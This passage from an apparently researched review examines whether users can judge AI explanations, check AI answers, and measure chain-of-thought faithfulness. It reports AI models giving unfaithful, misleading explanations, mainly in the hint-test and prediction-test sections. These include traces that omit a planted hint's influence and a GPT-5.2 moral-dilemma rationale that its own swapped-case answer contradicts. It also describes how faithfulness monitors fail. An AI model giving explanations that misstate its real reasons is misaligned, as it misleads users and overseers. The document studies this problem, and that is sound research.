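The gains on unanswerable questions are large. With the full Navigator, scores on answerable questions also rose, by 12.8 points for feature importance and 13.4 for response curves. Those scores should have fallen if people had simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often, so people had become better at separating what an explanation supports from what it doesn't.

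The restricted chatbot may also have made users more wary in general, even when a question was answerable. For response curves, its users' overall score implies that they did about four points worse on answerable questions than people who saw only the explanation. This calculation is shaky, because two of the published overall scores for feature importance are four to five points higher than their components allow. Xuan and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that both chatbots helped with answerable questions.

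Some of the improvement may also come from time and practice. People in the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and had to ask questions, while the others spent about 10 minutes and only looked. The extra time cannot easily explain why the full Navigator did better than the restricted chatbot, since those two groups spent similar amounts of time. The test came right after practice, so it is unclear how long the learning lasts.

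The experiment measured whether people understood explanations. It did not test whether they caught wrong answers or detected unfaithful explanations. The Navigator could not have helped them detect unfaithful explanations, because it describes types of explanation, not whether a particular chart is faithful to the model. For the bank's refusal letter, an honest description would state that a self-explanation cannot establish what led the model to its decision. That is useful to know, but it applies equally to every letter the model writes.

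### Whether a warning can be selective

Critics of teaching argue that a general warning lowers trust in all explanations because it doesn't identify the unfaithful ones. For example, a chatbot's notice that it may make mistakes appears beneath every explanation, good or bad.

The evidence supports the second half of this objection better than the first, because warnings often seem not to lower trust at all. Ventura and colleagues' limitations group trusted the predictions no less than the others did, and most of the law students who saw reassuring explanations approved the biased bail model despite a warning. A warning that has no effect, or that makes users equally suspicious of every explanation, doesn't help them tell which explanations to believe.

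Supporters of practice with feedback can reply that it teaches specific cues. How much this helps depends on how often a cue occurs in each kind of explanation. Suppose that 60% of a product's unfaithful explanations misquote the user's document, but only 10% of its faithful ones do. A user who used to accept everything learns to reject any explanation with a misquotation. She now accepts 90% of the faithful explanations and 40% of the unfaithful ones, so her faithfulness gap is 50 points, which is simply the difference between the two rates at which the cue occurs. If she learns to reject vague wording instead, and 30% of both kinds are vague, she will turn down 30% of everything and the gap will be zero. (All these figures are invented.)

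The reply therefore holds only where reliable cues exist, and it is uncertain how often they do. Contradictions between explanations are an imperfect cue. Bove and colleagues describe how two sound methods can explain the same decision differently because they rest on different assumptions, so a user trained to treat disagreement as a sign of unfaithfulness would reject some faithful explanations. Cues can also disappear when a developer updates the model, particularly if the update makes its explanations more plausible.

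For reasoning traces, Levy and colleagues' results suggest that people without training are poor at judging which steps influenced the answer. Feedback might improve their judgment if something in the text marks the influential steps. If nothing does, practice can teach them at most that they can't identify those steps from the text. A loan officer who learned this would no longer be misled by the letter that cites debt and leaves out the postcode's influence, but she would also have to disregard letters that give the model's real reasons.

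## Helping users check the answer instead of the explanation

If users can't tell from an explanation's text whether it is faithful, they might do better to check whether the answer is right. Researchers who hold this view want interfaces that make answers easier to check. They treat an explanation as an argument that users can test against the evidence, and which can be sound even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

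On this view, the correctness gap matters most, and the faithfulness gap matters little as long as users catch the wrong answers.

### Explanations that verify an answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps someone verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld wanted to account for a long run of disappointing experiments. Their standard is "complementary performance", meaning that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone.

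Fok and Weld's main illustration is a maze. An AI reports that the maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a user must either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws its route, she can check whether it crosses a wall and save her effort for the mazes where the AI failed. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, where finding a solution can take an extremely long time but checking a proposed one is quick.

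The check has limits even in a maze. A line that crosses a wall shows that this route fails, but another route may exist. A small change to the question can also remove most of the benefit. If the maze has three exits and the AI has to name the nearest, a route to one exit doesn't show how far away the others are. Fok and Weld therefore predict that the drawing would help only if it included the shortest route to each exit.

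Most explanations in earlier experiments were less useful than a drawn route. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a film review praises the special effects and the theme, then ends by calling the film terrible. The AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlighting may be perfectly faithful, but a reader has to read the rest of the review to discover that the label is wrong. Highlighting works much better when the AI reports that Einstein was born in Ulm and marks the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, because the reader can check the answer from that sentence alone.

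Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. They judge that explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. None of the other 24 tasks clearly shows an explanation producing this result. However, Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were published, and they acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree. The tasks also differed in many other ways.

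They consider faithfulness "largely irrelevant" for a single decision. A person may guess an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards. The justification misdescribes how the person found the answer, but others can still use it to check whether the answer is right. Conversely, a printout of every numerical weight in a large model would be faithful but useless for checking anything.

Users who detect a wrong answer also still have to find the right one. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that classifies only 10% of images correctly, and two users who can always tell when it is right. Working alone, Avery classifies 80% of images correctly and Blake 50%. If they accept the AI's right answers and classify the other images themselves, Avery reaches 82% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80) and Blake 55%. Both have a correctness gap of 100 points, but Blake still gets 45% of the images wrong.

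### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested the maze example in five studies with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023). They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer, or of doing the task themselves, against the likely consequences of a mistake, so overreliance is not an unavoidable bias. An explanation changes this calculation only if it makes checking easier. Reading an AI's argument about a passage, for example, may take as much effort as reading the passage.

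Participants in one study had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route to that exit highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route ran through a wall.

In mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted route made no detectable difference to how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are tedious to solve by hand, people clearly accepted fewer wrong answers when the route was highlighted. Their final answers in these large mazes also became more accurate, so they had not just become more suspicious of all the AI's suggestions.

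The best evidence for the role of effort comes from another group, which received the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right" and so on) beside the maze. These participants accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as those who saw no explanation. The list contained everything they needed to catch the AI's mistakes, but using it took a lot of effort.

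Two further results fit the same account. When the highlighting changed colour where the route crossed a wall, participants accepted none of the wrong answers, although only 15 people saw this version. In another study, with 114 people, overreliance was lower when solving a maze correctly earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the final study, 76 people put a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was hard or the explanation was easy to follow.

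These studies concern only wrong answers. The AI was simulated, so it had no reasoning that a route could describe, and faithfulness could not affect the results. The experimenters also made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible fault. Fok and Weld warn that real systems often go wrong for reasons that look credible, as with the film review, and then the explanation has no visible fault.

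### Arguments for and against an answer

Users who lack the knowledge or time to check an answer can still weigh arguments for and against it, which an AI could supply. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared such two-sided explanations with the kinds that chatbots usually offer.

In the study, 125 people who had finished high school judged DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. R1 is a reasoning model whose full trace is visible. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw eight problems, half of them with wrong answers, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

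The experimenters assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- **Answer only:** the problem and the model's answer.
- **Reasoning trace:** the answer and the complete trace that R1 produced before it.
- **Reasoning summary:** the answer and a summary of that trace, written by GPT-4o-mini.
- **One-sided justification:** the answer and an argument that it is right, written afterwards by DeepSeek V3, a different model.
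- **Two-sided explanation:** the answer and arguments for and against it, also written by DeepSeek V3.

The last column of the table is calculated from the published acceptance rates.

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correctness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
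| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but in their figures the correctness gap was practically the same with the reasoning trace. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who saw the trace accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones, while those who saw both sides accepted somewhat more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The two-sided explanation may still be preferable where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. They also describe it as the only condition in which people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than with the answer alone, but in their table, people who saw the reasoning summary also did both.

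Chance could account for much of this. Each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgments. For two rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100), or about 7 points. The two-sided explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points compared with the answer alone. That is about one standard error, a difference that often arises by chance. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each person contributed several judgments. Even the largest differences in the correctness gap, nearly 15 points, are only about one and a half standard errors. The experiment therefore can't establish which explanation was best, or whether any was better than none.

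The results also varied with how much people knew. When participants said they couldn't solve a problem, they judged 59% of answers correctly with the trace and 57% with the two-sided explanation, compared with 47% with the answer alone. When they said they knew the solution, they did best with the answer alone, at 80%, and worst with the two-sided explanation, at 62%. An argument against a right answer may have made some of them doubt what they knew. However, the experimenters chose participants who would rarely know the solution, so the second comparison is based on few judgments.

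After each problem, participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided justifications and only 57% of the reasoning traces. But a different model had written the justifications after R1 answered, so they could not be reports of how R1 reached its answers. The experiment did not measure whether participants believed the explanations were true accounts, so this result is not a faithfulness gap. It does suggest that people readily mistake an argument for a report, which makes it harder to get users to treat explanations only as arguments.

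To make the text look less like an account of the model's thinking, a designer might label it more clearly or present arguments on both sides. These ratings give little support for presenting both sides, because participants also said that 72% of the two-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

### Sources and documents

Users can often check the answer to a factual question if the interface gives them something to check it against. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared sources with explanations. They use "explanation" in the everyday sense of details that support an answer, without assuming that these details describe how the model arrived at it.

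The researchers first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Participants took contradictions in a response as a sign that it was unreliable, and looked for sources to confirm the details. In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources.

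Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. These contradictions arose naturally in AI responses, so the questions where they appeared may have differed in other ways too.

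It is less clear that people used the sources to check anything. *Show me the evidence* reports that Kim and colleagues' participants opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time, and suggests that people may have responded more to the credibility of the linked sites than to their contents. Kim and colleagues made sure that the sources contained correct information. They point out that links in real AI products are sometimes inaccurate or invented, and a user who never opens a link will not find this out.

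The fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* put two documents in the same window as the AI's verdict, so participants could open them with a click instead of following links. In early trials, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. To bring their attention back to it, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues had to change the question from whether the claim was true to whether participants would use the AI's verdict or do more research. Supporters of checking could take the early trials as a good sign, because people with the evidence in front of them seemed to have little use for the AI's explanation.

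In the full experiment, 208 people judged eight verdicts, half of which were wrong. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, a correctness gap of 38 points. This gap is much larger than any in the exam experiment, but the tasks are too different to compare. Everyone in the fact-checking experiment had access to the documents, so it can't show how much of the gap was due to them. Some claims may have been easy to judge from general knowledge.

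Adding a written explanation made little difference to the gap, which was between 37 and 39 points in all three conditions, but it did make people check less. Those without a written explanation opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% or 57% for those who had one. People often seem to have used the explanation as a summary instead of reading the documents. This did no measurable harm here, but it would if the explanation left out the part of a document that contradicted the verdict.

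Users also have to judge the evidence when they check an answer. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and some participants looked for other signs of quality, such as statistics. One wrote that "actual numbers and data from respectable sources" would usually persuade them to side with the AI, although the documents didn't show who had produced the numbers.

### Linking a claim to its calculation

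When a chatbot analyses a spreadsheet, the answer is often a number that doesn't appear in any document. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a system that lets users inspect where such a number came from. In their example report on an online shop, a chatbot claims that 31.3% of users drop out between adding an item to the basket and starting the checkout. A manager may wonder which users this refers to.

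The system lets the user point at the figure and see the steps behind it. The software selected visits from mobile phones in South Africa, found that 67.3% included adding something to the basket and 36.0% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second number from the first to get 31.3%. The figure is therefore a share of all South African mobile visits, not just those in which something was added to the basket. As a share of those visits, the abandonment rate would be about 47% (31.3 ÷ 67.3).

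This kind of explanation is faithful, which makes the answer easier to check. Ordinary software carries out and records each step, so a language model doesn't make up the steps afterwards. The record shows how the software calculated 31.3%, but not why the language model chose to look at South Africa or considered the figure worth reporting.

Law and colleagues tested the links in an experiment with 90 people, who rated ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four statements were wrong. One group saw only the statements, another also saw the program code behind them, and a third saw the linked steps.

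| Shown with each statement | Average rating of correct statements | Average rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Program code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Linked steps | 2.79 | −2.17 |

People who saw only the statements rated the wrong ones as more accurate than the correct ones. Showing the linked steps strongly reversed this, but the system had also marked each error in red, in both the statement and the steps. Participants could have followed the red marks without examining the steps, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of checking from the benefit of having the errors pointed out.

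The code group provides cleaner evidence, because nothing in the code was marked as an error. These participants still rated wrong statements well below correct ones, although about half had no programming experience or were beginners. One planted error was a claim about visitors aged 45 to 70, based on a calculation that left out the age filter and so covered everyone. Anyone who noticed the missing filter could tell the claim was unfounded.

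The experiment measured how accurate people thought the statements were, but not whether they acted on them or could tell a faithful record from an unfaithful one. Law and colleagues acknowledge that someone who recognises a wrong figure may not know how to correct it.

### Right answers with hidden reasons

The strongest evidence for checking answers comes from tasks where the user only wants a correct answer. Checking doesn't protect a loan applicant who was correctly refused but for the wrong reason, such as her postcode, because a loan officer who checks the refusal, however carefully, will only confirm it.

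Fok and Weld consider it a drawback when an explanation reveals that an AI system is right for the wrong reason. Someone who sees the bad reason may reject the correct answer, and even if she doesn't, she has to solve the problem from scratch. This makes the explanation less useful to a decision-maker who cares only about accuracy, but the applicant or a regulator needs to know about the bad reason.

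Fok and Weld therefore limit their claim to isolated decisions. They exclude debugging, audits and the legal right to an explanation, and they accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do. Much ordinary use falls under these exceptions. A loan officer who consults the same model every day makes individual decisions, but she also learns when to rely on it. If the explanations lead her to believe that it considers only debt and income, she will not expect it to misjudge a reliable borrower because of their address.

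Users often cannot check an AI's answer, and lending is another example. Nobody can look up whether an applicant will repay, and a refused applicant never gets the chance to show it. Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications on which an AI gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the advice turns out well in one case and badly in the other. They propose judging people's reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than they would, not by how each case turns out. That standard is fairer, but it still leaves a loan officer with no answer to verify. She can only ask whether the recommendation rests on good grounds, so it matters which grounds the model used.

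Herrewijnen and colleagues claim that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is also an objection to checking only the answer. They add that in high-stakes settings, a fluent but unfaithful explanation may mislead people more than having none. They offer no experiment in support, and the first claim is too strong as a general rule. Someone can safely follow a drawn route out of a maze if the route crosses no walls, however the AI found it.

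Checking the answer is not enough when a user takes an action that only makes sense if the model used the stated reason. For example, an applicant might pay off a small loan because her refusal letter cited her debts, or a developer might remove a feature from the model because explanations keep citing it. Both are relying on a statement about the model, so they can't find out whether the action will work by checking that the original decision was correct.

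Supporters of checking have a good reply, which is to check many answers instead of one. A bank or a regulator, though not an individual applicant, could do this without the explanations by comparing decisions on applications that differ only in postcode, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with religion.

Another possibility is to remove the recommendation. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that a medical AI could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. There would be no AI decision to explain, and the doctor could check each piece of evidence against the patient's records. But the model would still select the evidence and how forcefully to present it. If the patient's ethnicity affected that selection, the doctor could find every argument accurate and still not know that relevant evidence had been left out.

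## Whether faithfulness can be measured well enough to display

A loan officer who wants to know whether an AI refused an application because of the postcode can't find out by reading its explanation or checking its answer. She could learn this from a faithfulness indicator, but only if the test behind it works. The studies below evaluate such tests, but none measured whether people spot wrong answers or unfaithful explanations.

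### How the main tests work

In the most common test of faithfulness, an experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B differs from the model's first answer. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention that influence.

A changed answer does not prove that the hint influenced the model, because a model that chooses its words partly at random may answer differently the second time even without a hint. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) collected maths problems that Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, got wrong without a hint and right with one. When they asked again without the hint, the model solved 59% of them. Their hints pointed to the right answer, so the model was more likely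 to switch to the hinted answer by chance than in most hint tests. Experimenters can reduce the problem by making the model always choose the most probable next word.

In a second test, the experimenter deletes a step from the reasoning text or inserts a mistake, then has the model answer from the altered version. If the answer stays the same, the altered step probably didn't affect it.

The third test is whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on changed inputs. If the bank's model refuses an applicant and the explanation is the applicant's debts, an observer would expect it to refuse someone with the same finances at a different address. If the model approves that application, the explanation misled the observer.

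A hint test measures how often a model's explanations mention an influence that the experimenter already knows about. It can't reveal an unknown influence on a real customer's application, so its results suit a report on the model better than a label on a single explanation. A developer could run the other two tests on individual explanations.

### Disagreement over planted hints

Published results from hint tests vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young tested 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

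Part of this variation may come from how researchers decide whether an explanation acknowledges the hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 reasoning traces, all from cases where a model had switched to the hinted answer.

| Classifier | Traces counted as faithful |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 74.4% |
| Keyword search, then a panel of three language models for traces without a match | 82.6% |
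| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% |

The classifiers disagreed most when the hint was someone's suggested answer. The panel method counted 97.3% of those traces as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted only 53.9%. In a typical disputed trace, the model notes that a professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and says it also arrives at B. The keyword search detects the mention of the professor and counts the trace as faithful, but Claude Sonnet 4 counts it as unfaithful because the trace does not give the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

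Young calls both readings defensible, but the stricter one seems better for someone who wants to know what led to the answer. The model switched to B after it was given the hint, yet its explanation attributes the answer to independent analysis, so a reader would conclude that the professor's opinion made no difference.

The choice of classifier also changed how models ranked. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models under the panel method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. A developer could therefore improve a displayed faithfulness rate by switching classifiers, without changing the model. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which classifier is most accurate.

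The result also depends on which text the classifier examines. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Many products show users the answer and at most a summary of the trace, so an indicator based on the full trace could give a high score even when the text on the screen omits what influenced the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test. They argue that a readable account of a model's computation has to leave things out, so an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In their main experiments with three small models, the hint test labelled at least 80% of explanations unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the explanations labelled unfaithful. Replacing the whole reasoning text with three dots changed the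 answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. The text had evidently influenced those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

The models also wrote many explanations for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the hint rose to nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in metadata or in marks beside the answer choices, extra attempts made little difference. Incompleteness may therefore explain some omissions, but there is less reason to think it explains the others.

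Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. But their argument is less helpful to a refused applicant, who receives one letter rather than 16. If her postcode was the real reason and the letter leaves it out, she can't contest it, whether researchers call the letter incomplete or unfaithful. An indicator should mark down an explanation that omits a decisive factor, but label it as possibly incomplete rather than false.

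### Explanations that help predict the model

The prediction test avoids the dispute about what counts as mentioning a hint. It also keeps working when models become harder to mislead with planted hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used it on 18 models, with questions drawn from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each changed input differed from the original in at most two or so features, and five language models acted as the observers. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

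> Score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

In a hypothetical example, if observers predict 70% of a model's answers correctly without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped observers predict its answers on average.

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened about 7% of the time for then-frontier models and 13% to 15% for the smallest open ones. In one moral dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It said it was following a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

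In the income questions, changes in education or occupation made highly misleading explanations more common, but changes in race, sex or age did not, which is reassuring about hidden bias. The researchers think models mostly struggle to describe how they use the factors most relevant to the task. They leave open whether explanations would be as informative if a model had an incentive to conceal its reasons.

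Another result makes the score harder to interpret as a measure of faithfulness. When the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer, average scores for the five families fell from 30–36% to 28–33%. The self-explanations consistently scored higher, which suggests that they contain some information that only the model itself has. But the substitutes still scored roughly nine tenths as high, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the first model's computation. Much of the score therefore seems to reflect a sensible account of the task, which another model could also write.

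The test is also noisy for a single case, because a model that answers inconsistently will sometimes contradict a faithful explanation by chance. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimate that even an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would score only 78%. An indicator based on one or two changed inputs could easily give a false warning.

The researchers say their score measures the average case and may be inadequate where safety requires a worst-case guarantee. The score also varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. A developer could truthfully report that about 7% of a model's explanations are highly misleading, but the applicant still wouldn't know whether hers is one of them.

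### Judging one explanation at a time

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated eleven methods for detecting whether an individual explanation is faithful. The researchers collected over 1,000 reasoning traces from four models, on questions about logic, facts, mathematics and biology. Two experts labelled each trace faithful or unfaithful, and the researchers compared the methods' results with those labels.

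The table gives the lowest and highest F1 scores across the four subjects. F1 combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of unfaithful traces the method catches. A perfect score is 100.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35–44 | 35–47 | 10–38 | 14–35 |
| Deleting steps | 28–50 | 20–48 | 13–44 | 15–67 |
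| Inserting mistakes | 48–67 | 38–59 | 15–46 | 38–44 |
| Language model as judge | 68–79 | 65–76 | 51–71 | 42–55 |

Deleting steps was often no better than guessing. The best method was having a language model read the trace and judge its faithfulness, but it did worse on traces from the two stronger models. Shen and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more sophisticated misleading explanations. The scores may also be lower because F1 tends to fall when unfaithful traces are rarer.

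The judge may also be less accurate than an indicator that never gives a warning. On Gemini's traces, the judge's verdicts were right 65% of the time for logic and 72% for mathematics. Shen and colleagues put the share of unfaithful traces at roughly 15% to 25% even for the strongest models they tested. If that holds for these two subjects, an indicator that never gave a warning would be right 75% to 85% of the time.

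The labels are open to doubt because the experts couldn't observe what had led a model to its answer. They looked instead for signs in the text, such as skipped steps, unexplained reversals or one-sided arguments. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading applies to experts too. For example, the recorded reason for the label on a trace about which ethnic group loves dancing is "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". The two experts agreed closely, but only after discussing their disagreements and discarding the cases they couldn't settle.

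The instructions for the best language-model judge described much the same signs. It may have done better partly because it was doing the annotators' task, which is not necessarily the same as detecting unfaithfulness. Neither the experts nor the judge would find such signs in the letter that cites debt instead of the postcode.

The labels also changed over time. In the original paper, 185 traces with correct answers were labelled unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues found only 107 such traces in a later public release, although that release contained more labelled traces.

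### Detection when the answer is wrong

In both versions of the data, unfaithful explanations were much more common when the model's answer was wrong. In Shen and colleagues' published counts, 52% of explanations for wrong answers were unfaithful, compared with 23% for right answers. In the later release, the figures were 45% and 14%. A useful indicator would therefore need to work particularly well when the model is wrong.

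Angdembay and colleagues tested this by separating right answers from wrong ones. The table shows how often each method, given one faithful and one unfaithful explanation picked at random, rated the unfaithful one as more suspicious. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting steps, used as intended | 33% | 47% |
| Deleting steps, with the verdict reversed | 67% | 53% |
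| Checking whether earlier text supports each step | 63% | 54% |
| Language model as judge | 83% | 68% |

For wrong answers, only the judge identified unfaithful explanations detectably better than chance, and it did much worse than it had for right answers. Across all answers, knowing that an answer was wrong identified unfaithful explanations at least as well as any of the automatic metrics did. Much of what those metrics appeared to detect may therefore have been wrong answers.

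The deletion test gave reversed results for correct answers. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again after a reasoning step is deleted, so the test treats its explanation as unfaithful. A model that has built an argument around a predetermined answer can't recover as easily, so its explanation passes. In their experiment with three dots, Zaman and Srivastava also removed reasoning to see whether the answer changed, so this result weakens their evidence that the explanations were faithful.

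Angdembay and colleagues do not claim that detection is impossible. Their experiment was too small to rule out a modest ability, and they tested only one judge, the older model GPT-4o-mini, with one set of instructions. The annotators probably knew which answers were wrong, which may have made them more likely to call the explanations for those answers unfaithful. But deletion gave the same reversed result on traces from the hint experiment, where no annotator supplied the labels.

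A model's internal activity may eventually help measure faithfulness. For Llama's wrong answers, a classifier trained on this activity ranked about 67% of pairs correctly, but a similar classifier for Qwen did not clearly beat chance. This approach requires access to the model's parameters, which banks that rent commercial models usually don't have.

A detector also needs suitable training examples. The researchers told models to justify a given answer and trained classifiers to recognise the resulting explanations. The classifiers did well on these but showed no clear ability to classify the human-labelled ones. Sharma and colleagues also produced their fake headline explanations by instructing the model. Such explanations are easy to produce, but a detector that works on them may fail on unfaithful explanations that a model gives without being told to.

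### What a missing warning means

Even a fairly good test can mislead users if its errors cluster among wrong answers. Suppose a bank's model produces 1,000 explanations, of which 30% are unfaithful. The indicator catches 70% of the unfaithful ones and wrongly flags 20% of the faithful ones. Suppose also that 200 of the answers are wrong, half of these have unfaithful explanations, and the test catches only 40% of those. (All these figures are invented.)

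| Invented example | Right answers | Wrong answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Unfaithful explanations | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Unfaithful and flagged | 170 | 40 | 210 |
| Faithful but flagged | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Unflagged explanations | 510 | 140 | 650 |
| Unfaithful among the unflagged | 30 (6%) | 60 (43%) | 90 (14%) |

Overall, the indicator looks useful. Of its 350 flags, 210 (60%) are correct. Only 14% of unflagged explanations are unfaithful, compared with 30% of all explanations, so a loan officer who sees no warning has some reason to trust the explanation more.

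However, the officer doesn't know which answers are wrong. When the model has made a mistake, 43% of the unflagged explanations are unfaithful, three times the rate she would expect from the overall figure. The rate was 50% before the test, so the absence of a warning is almost no evidence of faithfulness in these cases. Judging by how users in earlier experiments read scores, she will probably still find it reassuring, and may take it as a sign that the refusal is right. She is then less likely to look for the mistake than if there were no indicator.

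The assumed catch rate of 40% is realistic. If its scores followed bell curves of equal width, a judge with 68% success on pairs with wrong answers would catch about 43% of the unfaithful explanations while wrongly flagging 20% of the faithful ones. For right answers, the same calculation gives a catch rate of about 69%, well below the 85% implied by the table. On these assumptions, an indicator built on that judge would perform worse overall than the invented indicator.

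Showing warnings but never an all-clear would reduce false reassurance only a little, because an officer who has seen flags on other applications will notice when one is missing. A plain statement of what one test found would be safer, because it can be accurate even while researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness.

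## Whether the interventions sharpen judgment or only lower trust

An intervention can make users accept fewer wrong answers simply by making them accept fewer answers overall. The random numbers that He and colleagues displayed reduced overreliance this way but barely changed the correctness gap. Reporting only overreliance would have made the random numbers look effective.

Researchers have studied this problem with right and wrong answers. None of the experiments below tested whether an intervention helps people spot unfaithful explanations.

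### Separating the two effects

The simplest remedy is to report the acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, which shows whether the correctness gap has changed.

A questionnaire about trust in general can miss an improvement in judgment. When Law and colleagues linked a chatbot's claims to the calculations behind them, people rated the right claims as more accurate and the wrong ones as less accurate. Yet their ratings of overall reliability did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the claims, perhaps because the two changes cancelled out.

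The correctness gap can also be misleading, because people sometimes agree with an AI by coincidence. Someone who knows the subject and ignores the AI will still agree with more of its right answers than its wrong ones, so an intervention that made people ignore the AI could widen the gap. To avoid this, researchers can have people answer before they see the AI's answer, then count only the cases where the two answers differ.

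Appropriate reliance is usually defined as accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this definition can produce contradictory diagnoses. If a person working with an AI does worse than the AI alone, she apparently should have followed its advice more often. But the same data may show that most of her mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that she should have followed it less often.

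Their framework compares her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers, and knows how likely each answer is to be right. It uses four scores:

- The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer, whichever is better.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score when choosing between the two answers case by case.
- The constrained benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's best score if she has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
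- The actual score is what the real person achieved.

Two losses follow from these scores:

> Reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)
>
> Discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss is the drop in performance from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the drop from following it in the wrong cases.

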